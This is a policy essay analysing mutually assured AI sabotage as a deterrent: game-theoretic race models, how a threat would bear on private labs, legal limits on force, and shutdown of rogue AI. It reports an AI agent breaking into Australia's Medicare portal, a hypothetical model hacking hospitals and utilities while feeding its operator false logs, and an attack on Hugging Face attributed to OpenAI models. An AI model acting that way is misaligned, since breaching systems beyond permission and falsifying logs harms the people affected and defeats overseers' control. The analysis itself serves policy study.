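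There is still little research on such risks. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that scholars have warned that military planners may rely on AI recommendations they can't inspect, and that autonomous weapons may act too quickly for a crisis to stay under control. The paper adds that scholars have done little to test these arguments beyond reviewing the literature. The ship incident supports the first warning, though it also shows that people can still catch the error.

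### Striking before it is too late

A government may also start a war because it thinks waiting is more dangerous. In the strike model, strikes on chip factories work best early, and a data centre may become harder to hit once its owner moves it underground. In both cases the attacker has limited time to act.

A small calculation shows how this affects the decision. Let *q* be the probability that a rival's project will turn out to be dangerous, *X* the loss if a dangerous project succeeds, and *K* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack would work with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later, by which time the government will know whether the project is dangerous. Attacking now has an expected cost of

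*K* + *q*(1 − *p*₁)*X*.

Waiting, and attacking only if the project proves dangerous, has an expected cost of

*q*[*K* + (1 − *p*₂)*X*].

Attacking now is therefore the cheaper option when

*K* < *qX*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose *q* is 0.3, *X* is 100 and an attack today would work with probability 0.7. If the government expects that probability to fall to 0.5, it attacks early only if doing so costs less than about 8.6. If it expects the probability to fall to 0.3, it will accept a cost of up to about 17.1. The evidence against the project is the same in both cases, but the government will accept twice the cost in the second because it expects waiting to reduce an attack's chance of success by more.

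Attacking early makes sense only if waiting would reduce the chance of success. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' argument against fortifying data centres. A laboratory that suddenly improves its security could also alarm a rival, even if its only aim was to keep out criminals.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues instead that developing AGI faster could make the world more stable, because governments are most likely to miscalculate in the ambiguous period before it arrives. MAIM is supposed to prolong that period. But faster development would also give a worried government less time to find out what its rival was doing, and if AGI did bring a decisive advantage, the ambiguous period would end in the outcome that government feared.

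MAIM's defenders reply that the danger of war comes from the AI race, because a state that fears a rival's superintelligence has a reason to attack whether or not the policy has a name. Even Mazarr, who thinks MAIM's threats are not credible, sees fear of a rival's lead as a possible cause of preventive war. If states would attack anyway, it is better that they discuss their escalation ladders beforehand.

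This defence depends on the prediction that states would attack anyway. Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war over AGI to be unlikely. If they are right, threatening sabotage could add to the danger, because states would have to prepare to carry out the threat. Cyber commands would have to break into laboratories in advance and recruit insiders, and military planners would list targets. A government that discovered these preparations might believe that an attack was coming.

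Another RAND exercise suggests that officials would disagree about this. Predd and colleagues ran it six times. The players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company said it had already reached AGI. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. A rival trying to predict Washington's response would therefore need to know which group the president was listening to.

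### Models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) begins with a game-theoretic model that has no sabotage. Two identical countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one will develop AGI, and it will benefit more than the other. Going faster improves a country's chance of winning.

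If being first is worth more than the added risk, the countries tend to race, even though both might be better off if neither did. If the risk is larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable because each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. A threat of sabotage might then help them settle on restraint, because a country that raced alone would expect to lose some of its advantage. The model assumes that both governments have the same information and agree about the risks, but this may not be true of American and Chinese leaders.

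*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, with sabotage as one of the choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. The payoffs below are illustrative numbers with that structure, not Root's own. Each pair lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

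| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Sabotage gives the United States a higher payoff whatever China does. If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. The same is true for China, so both countries choose sabotage and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

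This is not deterrence in MAIM's sense. In a single round of this game, a player gains nothing by showing restraint, because the other player does better by sabotaging even a cooperative rival.

Repeating the game could change this, since each government could promise to cooperate until the other stopped. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one, including its doubts about whether there will be a next round. Lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). A government that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). With the payoffs in the table, cooperation is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more.

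Root nevertheless finds that repetition makes the competition worse. This may be because the study also includes "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. If leaders think one side could soon win outright, they have little reason to value later rounds. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that the current round will be the last has a δ of at most 0.4, which is too low to sustain cooperation in this example.

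Adding pre-emptive strikes makes Root's game even less stable. Suppose that when both countries intend to attack, the one that moves first gets 3 and the other gets 0, instead of 2 each. A government that expected an attack would then want to strike first, and its rival would know this. Root finds that the two countries may still have reason to cooperate on nonproliferation if the model also includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous systems. But they would have to recognise those risks first.

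### Why nuclear war restrains and a shared AI disaster might not

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a government is considering a first strike to destroy its enemy's arsenal. *V* is the value of a successful strike, *I* is the initial cost of attempting it, *D* is the damage from nuclear war if it fails, and π is the probability that it succeeds. Waiting preserves the peace and counts as zero. The strike is worthwhile only if *V* exceeds the threshold

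*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If the strike has a 0.9 chance of success, the threshold is (1 + 10)/0.9, or about 12. If the enemy can hide most of its weapons and the chance falls to 0.1, the threshold is (1 + 90)/0.1, or 910. A more destructive war also raises the threshold, and MAD discourages a strike through both effects.

In Tan's AI race, π is the probability that the first AGI turns out to be safe. *V* is the value of owning it, *I* is the cost of deploying it and *D* is the damage if it is unsafe. The country that deploys first expects

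π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.

If the winner takes everything, the other country gains nothing from a safe AGI but suffers the same disaster from an unsafe one. It expects

−(1 − π)*D*.

The expected disaster appears in both expressions, so it cancels when a government compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose *V* and *D* are both 100, *I* is 1 and π is 0.5. Leading is worth 50 − 50 − 1, or −1, and following is worth −50. So a government would deploy an AGI that it expected to do more harm than good, because it expected following to be even worse. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets bigger.

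Tan's result depends on what happens when a country waits. Waiting keeps the peace in the nuclear case, but in the AI case Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the first country does not. If both held back, each would get zero, which is better than −1. So the model describes governments that have given up on mutual restraint, and doesn't show that restraint is impossible. Tan also treats the two countries as identical and gives the loser nothing, although a country with a secure nuclear arsenal might keep a great deal.

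A government has more reason to race if it trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 0.6 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.5. With *D* at 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10, which is more than the cost of 1, so it would race even if AGI were worth nothing to it. It would also have more reason to sabotage its rival, and if both governments thought their own work was safer, each could sincerely believe that its attack benefited everyone.

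### Would a threat of sabotage supply the brake?

Tan shows that a penalty that falls only on the country that deploys first can restore some caution. Tan proposes requiring developers to put up a deposit before deployment, which they would forfeit if they released an AGI without an independent safety certificate. Removing the suicide region completely would take a deposit of twice *D*. Tan accepts that this is impossible if *D* is the loss from global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

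Sabotage also hurts the leader in particular, so it can be added to the same equations, though Tan does not do this. Let *s* be the probability that sabotage stops the leading project before deployment, and *C* the damage it does to the project's owner. Assume that either country's project would face the same threat and that nobody deploys if the sabotage works. A government then prefers leading to following only if *V* exceeds

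(*I* + *sC*) / ((1 − *s*)π).

The size of the AI disaster still cancels out, but the threshold now rises with the probability of sabotage and the damage it does. The table uses the earlier values for *I* and *D* and sets *C* to 10.

| Probability of success or safety (π) | Threshold for a nuclear first strike | Threshold in the AI race, no sabotage | With *s* = 0.5 | With *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
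| 0.1 | 910 | 10 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 | 24 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.1 | 13 | 111 |

So a threat of sabotage can restrain a government racing to build AGI, but only a strong threat would stop one that values AGI highly. In the earlier example, with *V* at 100 and π at 0.5, the government keeps racing if sabotage has an even chance of working, and stops only when *s*, the chance that sabotage works, rises above about 0.82. That is close to the high threshold implied by a single government's decision. A certificate would also reward a developer for making its AGI safer, whereas a saboteur might attack a careful project as readily as a reckless one.

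Tan expects better monitoring to calm the race while both countries are far from AGI, because with reliable information neither has to fear a surprise. But near the end, a country that learned from monitoring that its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own, or under MAIM it could attack instead.

The risk of war can also make a threat of sabotage less credible. Suppose each act of sabotage might start a war that would hurt both countries equally. If sabotage were certain to follow any bid for AGI, the expected harm from war would cancel out, just as the harm from an AI disaster does, and would do nothing to discourage racing. But the follower can avoid the war by not carrying out its threat. The more dangerous sabotage looks, the more likely the follower is to back down, and a leader who expects this will assume a lower value of *s* and keep going.

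## Would the threat restrain a private company?

Models of an AI race usually treat a country as one player that decides whether to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly present MAIM as a response to "a rival state" that races towards a monopoly. In the United States, however, companies decide which models to train and how much of their research to automate. A foreign government that wants an American project to stop has to influence the company that runs it, the government that could overrule the company, or both.

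A private company could stop a training run within hours, but it has no armed forces to respond to an attack. Its host state can retaliate against a saboteur and regulate the company, but may know little about what is happening inside it.

Foreign governments may not distinguish between a private company and the state. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, which the Center for AI Safety funds, says it is safe to assume that China watches OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as government laboratories. Patell and Guest give three reasons why a rival might see company and state as one. Washington can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, and had already made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government and the companies may also develop closer ties, and foreign officials may believe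 those ties are close even when they aren't.

This makes a threat more likely, but it doesn't help the threat succeed. If Beijing threatens "America", someone there still has to be willing and able to stop the project.

### What a company stands to lose

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that companies' commercial incentives will affect American security, including whether AI systems stay controllable and whether the country keeps its lead. Those incentives also affect how a company would respond to a foreign threat. Its investors gain if it reaches superintelligence first, and they can lose no more than they invested. If sabotage led to a war, the public would suffer most of the harm.

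A company might therefore keep going when its government would prefer to stop. As before, a decision-maker is better off stopping only if the probability of effective sabotage exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from success and *L* the loss from sabotage. If a company would gain 100 from success and lose 60 from sabotage, it stops only if that probability is above 100/160, or about 0.63. If the government promises to cover four-fifths of the damage, the company's loss falls to 12 and the threshold rises to 100/112, or about 0.89.

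The government might also expect to gain 100, but it could lose more than the company because it would pay for the damage and face a higher risk of war. If it puts that loss at 100, it would rather stop the project at any probability above 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.89, the government would want to stop the project but the company would not, so the threat works only if the government can overrule the company.

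The government could instead be the one more willing to continue. If it cared intensely about beating China, it might value success at 400, which would raise its threshold to 0.8. A company without government cover would want to stop at 0.63, but officials might urge it to carry on.

Insurance could make a threat effective before any attack. Ordinary property policies exclude war damage, and since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. These exclusions can be hard to apply. After the NotPetya malware, which Washington blamed on Russia, spread through the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers cited a war exclusion, but New Jersey courts sided with Merck. Few lenders would finance a huge data centre without insurance, so a public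 threat might make the next data centre more expensive to build. But work on Stargate UAE continued after Iran threatened it, and a government can step in as insurer, as the United States did for terrorism in 2002.

Staff reactions are harder to predict. Israel's killing of Iranian scientists showed that sabotage can extend to individuals, and some engineers might leave a laboratory if they thought they were targets. Others might stay because they are patriotic. Many laboratory employees already want the option of slowing down, but they may not want a foreign intelligence service to force a slowdown.

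A company could also try to escape the threat by moving abroad. It can change its legal headquarters within months, but replacing its data centres would take years, and American export controls limit where it can take advanced chips. Moving would probably make the company easier to attack, because few other countries could protect it as well as the United States can.

### Why a government might let companies race

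In MIRI's essay, Abecassis argues that private ownership may change how a government sees inaction. The government may let companies keep developing superintelligence because it fears that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. A president would have to keep approving a state programme, but only has to leave private companies alone.

American politics in September 2026 fits this description. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium and warned about China in two television interviews on the same morning. He said the companies had a responsibility to make their own technology safe. The companies find it hard to slow down alone, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down together. Saunders notes that Congress had already drafted the antitrust bill the laboratories wanted, but that the AI bill getting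 a floor vote that week was a different one, about who pays for a substation.

A foreign threat would reach a company and a government that each expect the other to act. The threat might still change the government's mind by making it look risky to leave companies alone. But officials who believe China would gain from any American pause could easily take a Chinese threat as proof that they are right.

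### Four situations

How the threat works depends on the company's relations with its host and on where its data centres are. These are the likeliest answers for four situations:

| The company's situation | Who would threaten it | Who would retaliate | Would the host tolerate or join the sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its host backs it | A rival great power | The host | Almost certainly not |
| It is in conflict with its host | A rival great power | The host, perhaps less forcefully | Unlikely while the host wants its technology |
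| It has key sites abroad | An enemy of the country where the sites are | That country, perhaps with allies | The company's home state might tolerate it |
| It has outgrown its host | Many states, possibly including the host's allies | The company itself, the host, or nobody | Quite possibly |

### A company with its government's support

The first situation is closest to the one MAIM describes. China or Russia would make the threat, and the US government would have to decide whether to restrain the company or protect it.

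The government has not said clearly how it would protect a private company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls this a significant gap and recommends a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. Under this strategy, detailed plans would stay largely classified, while a short, deliberately less specific public statement would warn foreign governments. The agenda gives economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences as examples of responses. These might deter a thief, but probably not a government that believed its survival was at stake.

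Barnett and Scher describe a "Light-Touch" arrangement in which the government requires companies to keep out foreign states and helps them do it, but leaves chief executives or boards in control. They think this is likely in the short term. It would be a problem for MAIM, because government protection would make sabotage less likely to work while the company would still decide whether to stop. The host government would have little reason to join an attack. If the threat alarmed the government, it could ask the company to slow down and offer something in return.

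### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) is the best available example of conflict between a leading laboratory and its host government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

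On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's ruling on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warned that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in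 favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

It would be dangerous for a foreign government to assume that Washington wouldn't defend a company it had called a security risk. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude, but that doesn't mean it wanted Anthropic's research to stop. Some American intelligence work still involved Claude in early March, days after Anthropic's refusal. An attack would also hit American territory, and probably servers and power supplies that other companies used. Washington might feel less urgency about helping Anthropic recover, but it would have strong reasons to punish the attacker.

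The host government would also have little use for a foreign saboteur, since it cut Anthropic off from government business by itself. If it tolerated an attack, it would lose technology it might later want and show foreign services that they could reach other American laboratories.

In the dispute, Anthropic accepted the loss of military customers to keep two conditions in its contracts, so it might also resist pressure from a foreign government. But the financial harm was limited and Anthropic could sue, whereas a lawsuit would be little help against Chinese intelligence. A company that accepts losing some customers may still give way if it expects to lose its data centres.

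### Data centres in another country

A company with important sites abroad has to consider both its home government and the government that controls the land. For example, Iran tried to influence Washington by threatening Stargate UAE, a site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI shares with Emirati and other partners.

A threat against an American company's data centre abroad is easier to believe than one against a site in Texas. The host country may have weak armed forces, and its ally has to decide whether to fight over someone else's territory. International law doesn't treat an attack on a company's foreign property as an attack on the company's home country. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that an attack on the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* was not in itself an attack on the United States, because the ship did not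 fly an American flag, whoever owned it. The UAE could defend itself against a strike on Stargate and ask Washington for help, but American ownership alone would not give Washington the right to use force.

The two governments might also want different things. The UAE, whose own people would be in danger, might ask the company to move the most controversial research elsewhere. The United States might tolerate some damage to a foreign site, especially if the company then built more at home. It would have little reason to join the attack, because it could restrict chip exports to the site instead.

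RUSI's researchers ask whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned data centres on their territory, and what the companies would owe them in return. They also point out that most states don't know which of their essential services depend on which data centres. A government might agree to host an AI project without realising that an attack on the project would also interrupt the country's hospitals or banks.

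The threat may therefore be most believable against foreign sites, where it matters least. Companies can train models abroad, but the most important American laboratories do much of their research at home. If losing a foreign site only makes them concentrate their work in the United States, the project becomes harder to attack.

### A company that has outgrown its host

No AI company is stronger than the US government. But a company could become so important to a country's economy, defences or politics that officials could no longer risk confronting it. This would happen sooner in a small country than in the United States. Barnett and Scher doubt that governments would let a company become that powerful, because AI with capabilities such as creating new weapons of mass destruction directly affects national security.

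The history of the East India Company supports this view, but it also suggests that a government can be slow to take control. The company ruled much of India with its own army. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, but the British government didn't take over its rule until 1858, after a major rebellion. An AI company with a decisive lead might leave a government far less time to act.

Many foreign states, including allies of the host country, would have reason to threaten a company like this, but the company would be hard to deter. It has no population to protect, and its leaders might accept the loss of some buildings if they expected its AI to make them invulnerable. The company might respond to an attack with cyberattacks, and the attackers could then punish the host country, whose citizens had little say in the matter.

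The host government might privately welcome foreign help. Leaked documents showed that Pakistani officials approved some American drone strikes on militants in Pakistan in private while condemning them in public. A government that feared its own AI company could likewise give a foreign intelligence service information about the laboratory and then protest the sabotage. If the host consents, an operation on its territory doesn't violate its rights under international law, although the company might still have a claim in the host's courts.

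Only officials who were still independent of the company could give that consent. A government the company already controlled would officially call any sabotage an attack on the country. Foreign states would then face the country's armed forces, much as they would if the government had backed the company from the beginning.

### Could the host stop the project itself?

A government that wants a company to stop normally has easier methods than foreign sabotage, such as passing laws, going to court, or refusing permits. Sabotage becomes useful to the government only if these methods are too slow, or if officials want the project stopped without taking the blame.

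American methods may be too slow in some emergencies. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report published on 28 October, concluded that if an AI system escaped its operator's control and its electricity had to be cut, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (Heatmap News, 2026) reported that a shutdown would be harder and slower than many experts assume.

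The Brown report ranks six responses, starting with the most precise:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the AI from the network and cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. The authorities force internet companies to disconnect it.
6. The utility or grid operator cuts the power.

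In the report's main example, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it on rented servers. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and sends the company false logs. The original developer can't turn it off because the licence gave it no control over the adapted version. If the private companies won't act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Even if a court orders the power cut, the shutdown might fail, because in two recent cases backup generators kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

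This finding is less alarming when applied to a company that is deliberately racing. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with systems that nobody controls, and they note that misuse and ordinary failures involve owners whom the authorities can order to act. A laboratory carrying out an intelligence recursion has executives and bank accounts, and a judge can fine the company or jail people who disobey an order. But the order might take weeks, and the company could appeal. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a disaster that threatened civilisation.

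Foreign saboteurs don't need a court order, so they could act sooner than the American authorities, but they would face the same physical problems. They would have to find the right servers, and running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so there are more places to look. Backup generators would also protect a data centre against the attacks on nearby power plants that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A foreign service would usually know less about American data centres than the American authorities do, so most of these problems would be harder for it to solve.

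The obvious alternative is to give the host better legal powers. In July 2026, members of both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading companies to build a shutdown mechanism that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). The proposal followed the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who could use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide on a shutdown and give too little detail about how it would work.

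Companies are building their own shutdown systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Turning off one server would not be enough, because a powerful AI system runs across many machines. These shutdown systems could make a domestic shutdown much faster, but they would also give foreign hackers a new target. An intelligence service that gained control of a laboratory's emergency switch could stop its research without damaging any chips.

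A foreign threat might be most useful to officials who already wanted limits on AI, because they could argue that continuing development would expose the country to attack. But their opponents would accuse them of giving in to China, so the threat could make domestic limits harder to pass.

### Australia's response to OpenAI

In 2026, Australia turned to law to respond to harm from an American AI company. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

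OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address the Australian agency used for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials.

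Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). One was to consider a new criminal offence that would apply when a company's model causes harm and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

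Australia also plans to create a regulator that can fine companies for breaking mandatory safety standards, refusing independent checks of their models, or failing to report incidents quickly. The standards would apply to every leading AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) forecast new laws from 2027 and closer scrutiny of data centres.

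The incident was too small to show how a government would respond to a threat to its survival. Australia is also an American ally, and OpenAI admitted responsibility and apologised. Existing law may not have been much help either, because it was unclear whether the breach was illegal in Australia. Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether that was why OpenAI had avoided charges.

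Still, Australia found a way to put pressure on the company itself without persuading Washington to act or threatening American territory. If its plan becomes law, it could also get independent checks and prompt reports of dangerous behaviour, which are some of what Hendrycks and Khoja hope to get through threats. A company could refuse and leave the market, but it would lose customers to competitors that stayed. China has less of this leverage, because the leading American laboratories don't sell their models there.

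### The legal limits on sabotage

The United Nations Charter prohibits using or threatening force against another state. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. A standing threat to bomb a rival's data centres would therefore be unlawful unless the bombing had a legal justification, such as self-defence. The prohibition doesn't cover pressure that involves no force, such as sanctions and spying.

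The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states accept that a country may also act to stop an imminent attack. The traditional standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that such an act was justified only if the need was immediate and overwhelming and left no time for deliberation. Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, now interpret "imminent" more broadly and consider whether the defender will get another chance to stop the attack.

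The broader interpretation helps MAIM's supporters, who argue that a rival must act before superintelligence makes it helpless. But it still requires evidence that an attack is coming. A company that trains a powerful model hasn't decided to attack anyone, and its government may not have either. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the Charter.

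Private ownership makes self-defence even harder to argue. A state isn't normally responsible for a company's conduct unless the company acts under its instructions, direction or control, or the state adopts the conduct as its own. States have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights. China could accuse the United States of neglecting this duty, but neglect isn't an armed attack. Some governments also claim a right to strike an armed group abroad when the host state is unwilling or unable to stop it. This claimed right might cover a company whose AI had caused devastating damage in another country, but it wouldn't extend to dangerous research that had not yet harmed anyone.

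Most of the sabotage that MAIM envisages would be digital. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, compares the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical one. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, because it damaged centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. The table applies this approach to an AI project in peacetime.

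| Act | Probable legal position | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a laboratory | International law has no general ban on spying | Prosecute the spies, expel diplomats, impose sanctions |
| Corrupting a training run | Probably unlawful interference, but below the level of force | The same, plus countermeasures |
| Destroying chips through software | Probably a use of force | Countermeasures, and force if the damage amounts to an armed attack |
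| Bombing a data centre | A use of force and almost certainly an armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force |

When one state breaks international law, the state it harms may take countermeasures to make it stop. These are acts short of force that would normally be illegal, such as breaking a trade obligation. The victim has to aim them at the state responsible, so it must know which state that is. The United States claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force, not only an armed attack. A foreign saboteur that assumed only an armed attack would justify self-defense could therefore provoke a military response it didn't expect.

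Corrupting a training run is the hardest case because nothing physical breaks. France considers a cyber operation that affects its computers a possible violation of sovereignty, while Britain doesn't recognise a separate rule against such violations. Both accept that one state may not coerce another over matters the other is free to decide for itself. Sabotage meant to make a government change its AI policy looks very much like such coercion.

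The saboteur might plead necessity, a narrow excuse for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn off its leaking oil, and no state protested. A government that disabled an AI system already out of human control could make a similar argument, but the argument would be much weaker if the owner still controlled the project. Lawyers also generally agree that necessity can't excuse a violation of the ban on the use of force.

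### When may a state attack a data centre?

Once states are fighting, a separate body of law determines what they may attack. That law doesn't make an illegal war legal, so a state that had no right to use force couldn't justify a strike by pointing out that the building was used for military work.

A civilian building becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" includes intended future use, so a data centre training a model for an army's weapons could qualify before the model was finished. A data centre training a commercial model that might some day become superintelligence probably wouldn't qualify, because the advantage of destroying it would be too speculative.

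Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. RUSI's researchers explain that an attacker may lawfully hit such a site if it meets certain criteria, but would struggle to find out whether it does. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where they keep each customer's work, which they can move between sites. The attacker also must not strike if the expected harm to civilians, including from lost data and interrupted services, would be excessive compared with the military advantage. RUSI's researchers think that even if the Gulf data centres had hosted American or Israeli military work, the advantage would not necessarily have justified the harm.

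A company's relations with its government can therefore affect its legal protection. If the Pentagon stops using Claude, Anthropic's servers contribute less to American military action than those of a competitor with large defence contracts. But a rival state that wanted to prevent superintelligence would care most about which laboratory was closest to building it, whether or not that laboratory worked for the military.

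### Can seeking dominance be an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and describe sabotage as proportionate self-defence. The claim is weak as a statement of current law. "Act of war" is an older expression, and the UN Charter deals with force and armed attacks. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the ICJ found that the only limits on a country's armaments are those it has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. Building a very powerful weapon is therefore not an armed attack, even if rivals have good reason to fear it.

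The claim is more convincing as a prediction of how governments might behave. In 1962 the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba with the Cuban government's consent, and the United States used its navy to stop further deliveries. But it called the operation a "quarantine", because a blockade was traditionally an act of war, and relied on the approval of the Organization of American States instead of claiming self-defence. So leaders may use force in response to a new weapon even when they know the law doesn't clearly support them.

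Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. An earlier attempt to change them had limited success. In 2002 the United States argued for broadening the idea of an imminent threat to cover weapons of mass destruction. Two years later, a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general answered that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take it to the Security Council. China and the United States can both veto the Council's decisions, so it couldn't authorise sabotage against either of them.

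Private companies complicate the claim further because Hendrycks and Khoja are describing a state's bid for total power. A company may want customers and profits, while its government does little more than stay out of the way. A rival state would have to decide whether that government was following a national strategy or was just reluctant to regulate. If the rival decided that the company's lead was itself an act of war, American officials could say the same about a successful Chinese company, and neither government would need evidence that the other planned to attack.

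## What has been proposed to steady or replace the threats?

A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it helpless has a reason to attack, even if attacking is illegal. Several researchers have looked for ways to weaken that reason, mostly by asking the leading country to reassure its rivals or accept limits. Others propose making an attack too difficult or its consequences for the attacker too severe.

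### A promise not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States demonstrate "restraint" by committing not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it had AI that made doing so easy. A rival that believed this would have less reason to sabotage American projects. Patell and Guest accept that a bare statement would achieve little, so they look for "costly signals", promises that require a sacrifice to make or bring a penalty if broken.

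To reassure its rivals, a country has to risk a loss that it suffers only if it breaks its word. It could make a public pledge, if breaking it would ruin the country's reputation, or put down a deposit that it recovers only by behaving well. A loss that the country bears whatever it does later doesn't help, because a government that secretly wants to dominate its rivals would accept it just as readily as a peaceful one. Such a government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding war until its AI is ready.

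Such a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Superintelligence would both raise that gain and weaken the penalty, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A country that nobody could resist would have little to fear from foreign disapproval, and a deposit of $100 billion might be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger.

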